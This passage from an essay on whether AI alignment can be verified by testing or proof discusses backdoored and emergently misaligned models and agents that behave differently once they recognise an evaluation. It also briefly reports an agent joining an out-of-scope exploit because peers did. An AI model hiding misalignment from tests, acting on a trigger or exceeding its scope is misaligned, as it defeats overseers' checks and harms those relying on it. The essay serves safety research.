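where D is the number of possible situations and ν measures how far apart the participants' initial beliefs are. With a billion situations, D can swamp everything else even when there are few objectives. Participants with limited computing power, who have to estimate one another's beliefs by sampling, can do worse still. If their disagreement concerns one extremely rare situation, they may need a number of samples that grows exponentially with D. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where failure would be most dangerous, instead of trying to cover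 all of them evenly.

Some of his assumptions make the problem easier than it is in real life. In the basic model nobody lies, misunderstands or miscalculates, so he can fairly call it a best case for the participants. Other assumptions make it harder. His bounds hold for the worst objectives and beliefs he can construct, and a company's actual objectives may be very different. He also requires every pair of participants to agree. With 4,000 agents, that means about eight million pairs, whereas an operator who compared each agent with one written policy would make 4,000 comparisons.

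Agreement is also different from verification. The manager and an agent could agree exactly on how secure a change is, and the agent could then submit a different change. A checker can also confirm that an agent used only permitted commands without learning anything about its beliefs. Nayebi's bounds are best read as limits on how efficiently people can communicate a complicated target to a machine and to one another. He calls alignment "tractable in principle" if people limit the number of objectives and use the structure of the task.

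### When checking is cheaper than producing

At a meeting of the American Mathematical Society in 1903, Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. The answer was 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, or 2^67 − 1, which showed that this number is not prime. Cole reportedly spent his Sundays for three years finding the two factors, but anyone in the room could check them by following the multiplication.

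A solved sudoku is similar. The checker confirms that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains the digits 1 to 9 and that the printed clues are unchanged. Evidence of this kind is called a certificate. It is the strongest reply to the premise about summaries because people can check it without trusting its producer or repeating the producer's work.

But often only one of the two possible answers has a certificate. A completed grid proves that a sudoku has a solution. If a puzzle has none, there may be no comparably short proof, and the checker may have to rule out a very large number of attempts. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that someone can check in polynomial time, but the "no" answers need not have one.

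Likewise, misalignment is often much easier to certify than alignment. If someone claims that a particular input makes an agent expose customer data, the input itself is the certificate, and a checker can run the agent on it a few times to see what happens. The claim that no input does so covers every input anyone might type. A proof could certify that claim, and a small program can check a suitably written proof, but someone has to find the proof first, and it may not be short. Nayebi points out that some computations have no short transcript that a person could check.

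Some positive claims can be checked quickly. If a ticket asks an agent to make the failing tests pass without altering them, a reviewer can run the tests and compare the test files with the originals. This takes minutes even if the agent worked all night. A reviewer can also quickly check limits on what the agent can access. For example, a few lines of settings will show whether its account can reach the customer database. If it can't, that limit holds whatever the agent is trying to do, provided the software enforcing it works.

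Passing the tests does not certify that the agent repaired the underlying fault, though, because code that handles only the tested cases would also pass. A signed approval of the web page that makes subscriptions hard to cancel would certify that the company's policy panel had approved the page, but not that it was fair. Nobody yet knows what would certify that an agent would still treat customers honestly if it could profit by cheating them.

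Human limits therefore rule out verification by unaided inspection, but they do not by themselves make verification impossible. People can confirm a claim about a system far too large to read if the claim is precise and comes with evidence they can check. Where no such evidence exists, human slowness is often not the main obstacle. A reviewer who worked 10,000 times faster than her colleagues could review a day's changes in five hours, but she would still have to decide what counts as fair.

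## Can good behaviour confirm good values?

Suppose the company hired enough reviewers to read every change its agents made for a year, and the reviewers found nothing wrong. The company would know how the agents had behaved, but it would still have to infer from that record how they would behave the next year, on tickets nobody had written yet. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about what could justify such an inference.

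David Hume argued around 1740 that nothing could justify inductive inferences, if a justification has to show that they will not lead people astray. Their past success cannot show this, because treating past success as a guide to the future is itself an inductive inference. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought Hume's demand was unreasonable because deduction cannot meet it either, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains. People accept a rule of logic because it agrees with the particular inferences they find valid, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they trust more. Goodman held that induction needs no other kind of justification. But people still have to work out which patterns they should expect to continue, and in the 1950s Goodman showed how hard that is.

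### Grue and quus

Goodman's example uses an invented word, "grue". An object is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen date, such as 1 January 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first generalisation predicts that emeralds miners dig up in 2031 will be green, and the second predicts that they will be blue.

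Goodman rejected the obvious objection that "grue" has a date built into it. He argued that someone who grew up speaking of "grue" and "bleen" (the same idea with the colours swapped) would need a date to define "green". He proposed preferring words that people have long used in successful predictions, which he called entrenched. The philosopher Howard Kahane argued in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965) that this solution is also inadequate.

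In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised a related puzzle about rules. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies it to language models. In the puzzle, a teacher asks a woman for 68 plus 57. She has never added a number as large as 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise, so she should have answered 5. Every sum she had done before fits both rules. She cannot settle the matter by recalling that she learned to "count both heaps together", because the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way.

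Goodman's puzzle is about what will happen next, while Kripke's is about which rule someone was following all along. For an AI model, the equivalent of Kripke's question is which rule it learned in training.

Kripke answered that a community settles what counts as correct, because other speakers object when someone says 5. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, since following a rule means taking part in a practice where others can evaluate and correct what one does. Even if that is what "following a rule" means, the company would be satisfied with agents that reliably did the right thing.

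Even that can fail in a way that resembles quus. Barman and colleagues tested language models on addition and found that they were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they were trained on, then failed abruptly on longer ones. Someone who had learned the rule might make more mistakes as the sums got longer, but her accuracy should fall gradually. The researchers also examined six published methods for helping models generalise. Many extended the range of correct answers, some by a lot, but none removed the sudden collapse.

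### Arvan's argument

In the journal AI & Society, Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, used both puzzles to argue that nobody can reliably align a large language model. He summarises the argument in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, published in Scientific American.

By his figures, ChatGPT has about 1.75 trillion parameters, and people can type anything into it, so the number of functions it might have learned is infinite for practical purposes. A function here is a rule that fixes what the model does in every situation. Researchers have to infer the function from what they observe, but they can observe only a tiny fraction of the situations the model might face. For example, no safety test has given a model real power over humanity.

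Arvan then compares two functions that a model might learn. One is "tell humans the truth". The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Every observation before that moment fits both. The date has now passed without any model taking power, which rules out the second function, but anyone can write another with a later date or a different future event. For every aligned function that fits the evidence, infinitely many misaligned ones fit it equally well but lead to different behaviour later. Arvan concludes that observation can never show which function a model learned, so people can discover misalignment only after the model misbehaves.

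He argues that giving the model a better goal would not help, because "Do what is best for humanity" also has endless misaligned interpretations that fit everything the model has done so far.

Interpretability research tries to work out what the parts of a network do. Anthropic, for example, has isolated millions of patterns inside a model that appear to correspond to concepts. Arvan argues that this research doesn't avoid the problem, because researchers have to interpret a network's internal activity from observation, just as they do its answers. A pattern that has so far been active whenever the model told the truth might represent truthfulness, or it might represent truthfulness only until some future event and something else afterwards.

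Philosophers disagree about how much internal evidence can add. Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that current methods are too fragile for attributing states like beliefs or desires to a model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi respond to broader doubts about internal evidence in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks contain explanations researchers can extract and that how well an explanation fits a model is a well-defined question. They require explanations to be causal and falsifiable, so a researcher can alter the pattern an explanation describes and see whether the model's behaviour changes as predicted.

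A model whose parameters no longer change also differs from an emerald, which weakens Arvan's example. It can start lying on a given day only if its input reveals the date, and a tester can supply a false one. Other triggers are much harder to fake. A tester can simulate control of a power grid, but a capable model might notice that the grid isn't real.

### What passing tests does to the odds

Probability theory gives a precise version of Arvan's point. Suppose that before testing an agent, an evaluator thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that it is aligned. Bayes' rule determines how she should revise them:

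odds after = odds before × (probability of the results if aligned ÷ probability of the results if misaligned)

If a misaligned agent would behave exactly like an aligned one in every test, the two probabilities are equal, so the fraction is 1. The odds stay at 9 to 1, even after a million tests. The evaluator is still 90% confident that the agent is aligned, but only because she was 90% confident before the tests.

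Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a more general result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. He counts a hypothesis about a model's alignment as verifiable only if no rival hypothesis would produce the same distribution of test results. He proves that a finite set of behavioural tests cannot identify a unique hypothesis if the model's behaviour can depend on signs that it is being tested. He adds that the tests can still expose failures and narrow the possibilities to a set of hypotheses that all predict the same distribution of results.

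The evaluator's initial 10% doubt probably covers several kinds of misalignment. Suppose she assigns 9% to a careless agent that would fail one test in a hundred, and 1% to an impostor that would pass every test and misbehave later. The chance that the careless agent would pass 300 tests in a row is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. After 300 clean tests, the odds that the agent is aligned rise from 9 to 1 to about 62 to 1. More clean tests would bring the odds closer to 90 to 1 but never above it, because the impostor would pass those tests too. This limit depends on how probable the evaluator thought the impostor was before testing.

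### Would the same argument condemn a bridge?

Any hypothesis has infinitely many rivals that fit the same data but predict a change on some future date. This alone doesn't make alignment unverifiable, or the safety of every bridge would be unverifiable too. A bridge that has stood for 50 years might be certain to fall at noon on 1 March, and gravity might reverse next Tuesday. Both suggestions fit all the data, and engineers rightly ignore them. They know that steel fails from causes such as rust, fatigue and overloading, none of which is triggered by a particular date.

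Arvan argues that models differ from bridges because a model that had misaligned goals and could reason strategically would do best to hide them. This difference is real, and it makes the impostor more probable. But Arvan supports his claim about models with observations that they have deceived people and recognised tests. His argument works only if observation can't make some hypotheses about models more probable than others, and it can if these observations are evidence of how models will behave in future.

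His paper also concludes that misalignment is always far more probable than alignment, because misaligned functions vastly outnumber aligned ones. That does not follow, because infinitely many misaligned functions can share a very small total probability. If the first has a probability of 0.5%, the second 0.25%, and so on, halving each time, they add up to 1%. They cannot all have the same nonzero probability, because the total would exceed 100%. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens such arguments to the creationist claim that working proteins are so rare among possible ones that evolution could not have found them. Neither evolution nor training picks at random from all the possibilities.

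Learning to start lying in 2030 would not improve a model's performance on its training data, so training gives the model no push towards it. Models also often generalise as their developers hope. For example, models trained on English instructions can follow instructions in other languages, even though the rule "follow instructions only if they are in English" would fit the training data just as well.

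A more worrying rival is that the agent could have learned to win approval rather than to write correct code. Training would reward this, because raters can approve code that only looks correct. "Win approval" is a simple rule that doesn't mention a date, and it fits the ratings better than "write correct code" does. The reason to fear this rival more than others comes from knowing how the agent was trained, not from Goodman's puzzle.

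Two functions that differ on some inputs may still agree on every input they receive in practice. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that an AI's motivations need only produce safe behaviour on the dangerous inputs it actually receives. If the company's agents have no access to the customer database, what they would do with it matters less. This makes the evaluator's task smaller, though she still has to know which inputs the agents will receive.

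### Trusting a colleague

Arvan accepts that people pose the same problem. Nobody can prove that a colleague will not betray the company next year. Arvan thinks that AI, like people, will need policing and social pressure. But people have more evidence about one another than a record of good behaviour. A new colleague has a body, a childhood and a set of needs much like everyone else's, so her employer can draw on long experience of similar people.

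A model may use a word as people do but mean something different by it. *Concept Alignment* (2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in the grass. The word might mean "rabbit", but the scene fits other meanings. Similarly, an agent that uses the word "fair" correctly in a thousand tickets might still have a different concept of fairness from the manager's, and the difference would show only in an unusual case.

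People can also respond when their trust is misplaced. The essay *Why Human Alignment Works Without Interpretability* (2025) argues that people can rely on one another without reading minds if they have roughly equal power, belong to a wider society and really respond to feedback. These conditions fail under authoritarian governments, which suppress the people who would correct them, and with sociopaths, who may appear to respond to social norms while exploiting them. Usually, though, no one person can overpower everyone else. A company whose 4,000 agents all run on one model has less protection, because a flaw in that model could appear in all of them at once.

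Barman and colleagues also point out that other people keep correcting a speaker throughout her life, whereas a model is tested against a benchmark, a fixed record of judgements about fixed cases. The company can reduce this difference by continuing to correct its agents after deployment, but only for mistakes that someone notices.

### When training teaches more than its examples show

Training favours some functions over others, but developers can be wrong about which. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a case of what they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples that all showed an assistant responding to a request for coding help with insecure code, without disclosing the flaw. The resulting model also misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. It gave malicious advice, and it sometimes said that AI should enslave humans.

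The team ran a control in which the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the broad misalignment did not appear. This suggests that the model had learned something about the assistant's apparent intentions, as well as a habit of writing bad code. In another version, the assistant wrote insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and the model was broadly misaligned only when that phrase appeared. A tester who did not know the phrase could have run many tests without seeing the misalignment. Because the researchers built the trigger in deliberately, the result shows that a model can behave well in tests and still be misaligned, but not how often ordinary training produces such a model.

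*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same effect in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B after fine-tuning on risky financial data. The rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, the average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2, and the score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%. The financial examples fitted both "be reckless about money" and "be a bad assistant" equally well, and the model learned something closer to the broader lesson.

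Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to see whether a model could learn a narrow task without becoming broadly misaligned. They found no strong run that fitted the training data equally well and stayed better aligned overall. The model's internal activity on each evaluation question before the narrow fine-tuning could also be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Fine-tuning shifted that activity in partly similar ways on the training examples and the evaluation questions. These findings suggest that the broad misalignment depends partly on how the original model represented the questions, so people could not detect it from the training examples alone.

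In the Llama experiment, the researchers took an internal pattern associated with honesty from the original model and used it to steer the misaligned one. Depending on the method, this raised the honesty score to 74.6% or 79.4%, higher than before the harmful training, but lowered the rate of misaligned answers only to 20.8% or 24.2%. The honesty pattern had evidently survived the fine-tuning, but restoring honest answers removed only part of the misalignment.

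Emergent misalignment shows that a model can learn more than its training examples show. It also counts against Arvan's claim that evidence cannot favour one learned function over another, since researchers have seen broad misalignment arise from different data and in different models. An evaluator who knows that a model's training included reckless financial advice should raise her estimate that it is broadly misaligned, and she can check by asking it about other subjects. But she has no comparable measurements of how often ordinary training produces a model that passes every test and misbehaves later.

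## How much can testing show?

Past behaviour is some guide to future behaviour, even though Goodman's and Arvan's examples show that it is always consistent with more than one prediction. An evaluator who accepts this can ask the more practical question of how much a given number of tests should change her mind.

A single failed test can show that an agent does not meet its specification. The strength of the evidence from a passed test depends on how many tests the evaluator ran and how rare a failure she is worried about.

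### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and the evaluator tries it on n tasks that she picks independently from the work it will do. It passes each one with probability 1 − p, so it passes all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long run without failures would be surprising. She looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

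(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, an evaluator can be 95% confident after n independent tests without a failure that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 300 clean reviews in the earlier example therefore supported a bound of 1%. "95% confident" means that if the true rate were higher than the bound, a clean run of that length would have had less than a 5% chance. If one of the n tests fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

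To show that a failure rate is below one in a billion, she therefore needs about three billion tests without a failure. If a person had to judge each result and took 15 minutes, as the company's reviewers do, this would take 750 million hours, or a year's work for 375,000 people.

A failure rate of one in a billion may still be too high. If a system takes a billion actions a day, an evaluator who has run a million clean tests cannot rule out 3,000 failures a day, and after a billion clean tests she cannot rule out three. To show that the system should fail less than once in some period, she needs three times as many clean tests as the system takes actions in that period. For one year, that is about 1.1 trillion tests.

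Rare failures also add up faster than people tend to expect. If each action independently has a probability p of failing, the chance of at least one failure in N actions is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at one in a billion, a system that takes a billion actions a day has a 63% chance of failing at least once on its first day and a 99.9% chance of failing within a week. Großmann adds that p may not stay constant, because competition can favour behaviour that improves an agent's performance at the expense of its alignment.

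### What engineers found with aircraft software

Engineers who build flight controls met this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA considered a typical requirement that the chance of failure during a ten-hour flight be no more than one in a billion. A system that just meets it would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected time to the first failure to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies. One observed failure would also give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

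They also considered whether developers could save time by extrapolating from their progress in removing faults. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the developers would reach the required reliability after removing 23 faults, but finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs in the experiment, that time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

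The obstacle is the number of inputs rather than the passage of time. A flight control system might process ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour flight contains 360,000 chances to fail. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, checking the same requirement would take about 16 months. The company's coding agents are closer to this case, since the company can run many copies at once on old tickets. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that someone or something also has to decide whether each answer is right, which often takes longer than producing it. A program can confirm in seconds that a change compiles, but a person has to judge whether a cancellation page is fair, and people can't make three billion such judgements.

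Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian probability. If an evaluator begins by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, and the system then runs for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is only 50%. She can be more optimistic only if she had good reasons for optimism before the test, such as knowledge of how the engineers built the system.

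The same arithmetic applies to self-driving cars, though the target is less demanding. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far such cars would have to travel to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. There were 1.09 road deaths in America for every 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about 12 and a half years. If the software changed substantially during that time, the earlier miles might no longer count.

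Testing can show that a system meets less extreme targets. If ten copies of a program run for a year without failing, that supports a bound of about one failure in 29,000 hours, which may be enough for a system whose mistakes people can catch and undo. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can meaningfully quantify software reliability in at least some cases, and that those who only follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing for systems at its most demanding safety level, but another part acknowledges that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate that way. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical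 Systems?*, accepts that tests can establish an upper limit on the rate of unsafe failures but finds that limit too high for aircraft.

### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

The rule of three uses only whether the system passed each test. Tests of a language model can provide more information, because the model chooses its words partly at random. The same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and dangerous instructions on the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given behaviour the prompt's elicitation probability. A model might pass a test on two prompts even though it had a one-in-a-million chance of failing on one and a one-in-ten chance of failing on the other.

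Jones and colleagues measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the prompt makes the model fail. As the set of prompts grows, the highest probability in it rises in a regular way. Suppose it is 10^−6 for 100 prompts and 10^−4 for 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be about −2.7 for 10,000 prompts and −1.8 for 100,000, which is a probability of about one in 60. People can therefore use a test of 1,000 prompts, none of them likely to cause a failure, to anticipate a prompt that is much more likely to cause one once users have sent 100,000.

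More formally, if Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the forecast assumes that

−log Q(n) is proportional to n^(−k)

for large n, where the researchers estimate the constant k from the ten highest probabilities in the test set. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of rare maxima such as record floods, gives some reason to expect this pattern, although it also allows for others.

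The team tested the method on prompts meant to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 86% of the time. Across all the sizes they tried, it was that close 72% of the time. A forecast that is too low gives developers false reassurance. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones.

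The researchers ran a similar experiment on misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions assigning a model various jobs and personalities, and gave it multiple-choice questions in which one answer was misaligned, such as avoiding being shut down. Their forecasts of the highest probability that any instructions would give the misaligned answer were off by an average of 0.05. The average error rose to 0.14 when none of the test instructions had made that answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most needed.

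This improves on the rule of three because the evaluator learns something about failures that have not yet happened. But it extrapolates at most a thousandfold, and going from a test of 1,000 prompts to a billion would require a millionfold extrapolation. It also relies on failures becoming gradually more likely towards the extreme. If a hidden trigger phrase causes the failures, prompts without the phrase may show no trend, and the evaluator will be confident in a forecast that is too low.

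### A driving test for values

*Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) asks when a short exam could verify that a robot shares a person's values, much as a driving test is meant to show that someone can drive. It finds that two questions can be enough if the evaluator already knows a lot about how the robot makes decisions.

In one example from Brown and colleagues, a robot moves across a grid representing an island. The person values reaching a green goal square at +50, each white square the robot crosses at −1 and each blue square of water at −50. The robot has its own weights for the three colours, and the person does not know them. Brown and colleagues assume that the robot always acts to maximise its total reward, and that this reward is a weighted sum of features the person also recognises, in this case the colours.

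In each of the exam's two questions, the robot chooses between two routes. One question tests whether it would rather reach the goal than cross more white squares, and the other whether it would rather cross white squares than water. Each answer is an inequality that the robot's weights must satisfy. The researchers work out in advance which inequalities guarantee that the robot's best move from every square is also best by the person's values, then discard those that follow from the rest, which leaves two on the island. A robot whose weights were all twice the person's would pass, as it should, because it would take the same routes.

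They also prove that two test environments are enough to verify a robot, within a chosen tolerance, across infinitely many others that have the same possible states and the same rewards but different actions and physical rules. This assumes the evaluator can design the two environments herself and see everything the robot would do in each. Working out the robot's exact reward would take more tests, but she only needs to know whether the robot is acceptable.

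Under these assumptions, the exam does not have to rely on repeated sampling, because a few answers constrain the weights and the weights determine what the robot would do in every situation. The guarantee does not hold without the assumptions. Brown and colleagues show that exact verification is impossible if the evaluator can only ask which action the robot would take in a given state, because the robot might choose differently the next time. In a driving simulation with simulated human preferences, the best exams classified every robot correctly, and one did so with six questions. In a small pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72%.

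The requirement that reward be a weighted sum of features is less restrictive than it sounds, since the features can be complicated and a neural network can learn them. The assumption that the system consistently maximises any reward is harder to justify. Nobody has shown that the company's coding agents do this, or listed the features such a reward would contain. The exam also relies on the robot reporting its preferences truthfully. An agent that had learned which answers earn a pass could give them and then act on different preferences.

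### When tests do not represent the work

The rule of three holds only if real tasks are like the ones tested. Jones and colleagues explicitly make the same assumption, that test prompts and real prompts come from a single source. But they warn that attackers may adapt to a model and users may put it to new uses.

Even a small share of unfamiliar work can greatly weaken the guarantee that testing provides. Suppose an agent passes a million tests drawn from last year's tickets, which bounds its failure rate on such tickets at three in a million. The company then lets customers write to the agent directly, and one request in a thousand is unlike anything in the tests. The agent might fail on every one of those, so the evaluator can guarantee only that the overall failure rate is below about one in a thousand. Another billion tests on last year's tickets would not improve this bound. She would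 learn much more by testing the agent on a few thousand of the new requests.

To make a defensible claim, an evaluator has to describe where the tests came from. After 30,000 tests without a failure, the evaluator might report with 95% confidence that this version of the agent fails on fewer than one in 10,000 tickets of the kind the company received in June. That would help a manager decide whether to let the agent handle similar tickets in July, but would be much less useful for deciding whether to give it control of payments.

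The rule also requires the tests to be independent, meaning that one result does not change the odds of another. Copies of the same model can easily violate this. Suppose a supplier's server returns an unusual error on one day in a thousand, and the error makes all 4,000 agents submit bad changes for the whole day. The long-run failure rate is one in a thousand. But a year has a 69% chance of passing without such a day, and in that year the agents would submit 73 million good changes. An evaluator who counted these as independent tests would put the failure rate below one in 24 million. Only the 365 days are independent, so she can conclude only that the rate is below 0.8%.

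Aircraft engineers once hoped to avoid impossible amounts of testing by using several versions of a program that would fail independently. If three teams each wrote a version that failed on one input in a thousand, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together on one input in a billion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can confirm this independence by experiment, because that would require observing joint failures that are supposed to be too rare to observe. Experiments with separately written programs had also given reason to doubt that their failures were independent. There is even less reason to expect independent failures from agents that run on one model than from programs written by different teams.

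Agents can also influence one another. In the attack on Hugging Face that Großmann describes, the agent that judged the exploit out of scope gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Testing that agent alone would not have reproduced the pressure to join in.

### When a model recognises the test

A language model is trained on a great deal of text about tests, and it may behave differently when it detects one. This ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. A flight control program lacks it and responds only to its inputs, whether or not someone is testing it.

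There is fairly strong evidence that models can tell when they are being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues showing that leading models can distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use much better than chance. Models that reason in writing before they answer sometimes remark that a prompt looks like a benchmark. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, reported that the rate of such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run.

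These remarks are an imperfect measure because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and behave as it would have anyway. Several studies have found that models refuse more requests and get higher safety scores when they remark on being tested. That association alone does not show that awareness causes the refusals, since the prompts that look most like tests may also be the most obviously harmful. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) provide better evidence from an experiment in which they altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test. This changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

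Training a model on descriptions of tests may be enough to raise its score. Großmann cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues (2026), who fine-tuned models on texts describing how evaluations work. The models then refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. Researchers cannot tell from the benchmarks whether the models became more cautious everywhere, which would be a real improvement, or remained as compliant as before in ordinary use, which would make the higher scores misleading.

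Santos-Grueiro shows how large the difference between a test and real use can be. In his simulation, an agent has to cross a grid without falling into lava. All 1,000 test layouts have a bridge with guardrails beside it. A safe agent avoids lava everywhere, while a second agent takes the safe route when it sees many guardrails and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 simulated runs under test conditions, the safe agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second agent 0.008%. When only half the layouts had guardrails, the safe agent failed 0.024% of the time and the second agent 48.4%.

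Ordinary sampling error shrinks as an evaluator runs more tests, but testing more layouts with guardrails would never have distinguished the two agents. The lava example illustrates Santos-Grueiro's theorem that a finite set of tests cannot single out one hypothesis about such an agent. The theorem also assumes that two possible agents act identically in every tested situation and differently elsewhere. In the proof, the probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Each step is equally likely under either agent, so each record is too, and no method of scoring the records can tell the agents apart.

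The theorem assumes that two such agents exist, and that assumption already contains most of its conclusion. Santos-Grueiro calls the result conditional rather than universal. The theorem does not show how likely training is to produce the second kind of agent, but it shows that more tests of the same kind cannot rule that agent out. To do that, an evaluator needs something else, such as different test conditions, knowledge of how developers trained the agent, or access to its internals.

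To show that a language model could behave this way, he fine-tuned a small one, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, to answer with the label "refuse" when its standing instructions announced an evaluation and "comply" when they announced real use. It did this perfectly on prompts it had not seen. An evaluator who always announced the evaluation in the standard way would have seen only refusals. He built in the switch deliberately, as Betley's team did with their trigger phrase, so the result does not show how often such models arise by accident.

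The model's switching also depended on the wording of the announcements. When he reworded them but kept their meaning, the model gave the intended label in only 15.9% of 2,880 cases, and about two thirds of its answers contained no valid label at all. He takes this as further evidence that evaluators can learn little about a model's underlying rule from one test format. The result is also somewhat encouraging for evaluators, who could have exposed this model just by varying the wording. A more capable model might respond to the meaning of an announcement, or to subtler signs, and rewording would then reveal much less.

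### Making tests harder to recognise

If an agent cannot tell a test from real use, it cannot behave differently in the two. Santos-Grueiro proves a version of this that also covers partial recognition:

V ≤ √(2 × I)

*V* is the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in real use. *I* is how much information, in bits, all the agent's observations give about whether it is in a test or in real use, when the two are equally likely beforehand. If *I* is zero, *V* is also zero, and the tests are a fair sample of the agent's behaviour.

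The bound is much more helpful for common than for rare misbehaviour. If the agent's observations carry 0.02 bits about whether it is in a test, then something it never does in tests could happen up to 20% of the time in real use. Cutting this information a hundredfold, to 0.0002 bits, lowers the ceiling to 2%. To lower it to one in a million, the evaluator would have to keep the information below half a trillionth of a bit, and nobody could measure, let alone achieve, that degree of realism. These are upper limits, and an agent with no tendency to change its behaviour would stay far below them.

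The company could still do a lot to reduce the leak by replaying genuine tickets in a copy of its real systems, with the original file names, other agents' half-finished work and the usual delays. Some differences would be hard to remove. An agent might notice that nobody answers its messages, or that a payment it sent never appears in the bank's records. The actions that worry the company most are also the hardest to stage convincingly, because a realistic test of whether an agent would misuse access to customer data comes very close to giving it that access.

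### Comparing two agents

Choosing between agents takes far fewer tests than certifying one. Suppose the company runs its current agent and a proposed replacement on the same 10,000 tickets. The current agent fails on 100 and the replacement on 50. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 12, so a gap of 50 is very unlikely to be luck. The evaluator has shown that the replacement is better on tickets like these. She is far from showing that it fails less than once in a million tickets, but she may not need to if the company will use one of the two agents anyway and people can correct the mistakes.

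Comparisons of this kind can also be right despite some flaws in the tests. If the tickets are all a little easier than the real work, both agents will look better than they should, but their order may still be correct. Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem because it can affect one agent more than the other. In the training run that OpenAI and Apollo Research described, remarks about testing became about ten times as common. If a later version of a model scored higher on safety than an earlier one, it might have become safer, or it might have become better at recognising the test. An evaluator could check for the second possibility by rescoring both versions on replayed work with as few signs of testing as possible. If most of the improvement disappeared, she would have reason to doubt that the later version was safer.

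## Do theorems about computation rule out a proof of alignment?

A proof can cover inputs that nobody has tested, so it might give assurance about rare failures that testing cannot. Several papers argue that mathematics rules out such a proof for alignment. Großmann relies on two of them to conclude that alignment is not solvable in general, although he allows that narrow versions of the problem may be. Most of these arguments go back to a theorem Alan Turing published in 1936.

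### The halting problem

The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program is not enough, because a program that has run for a year might stop in the next minute or never.

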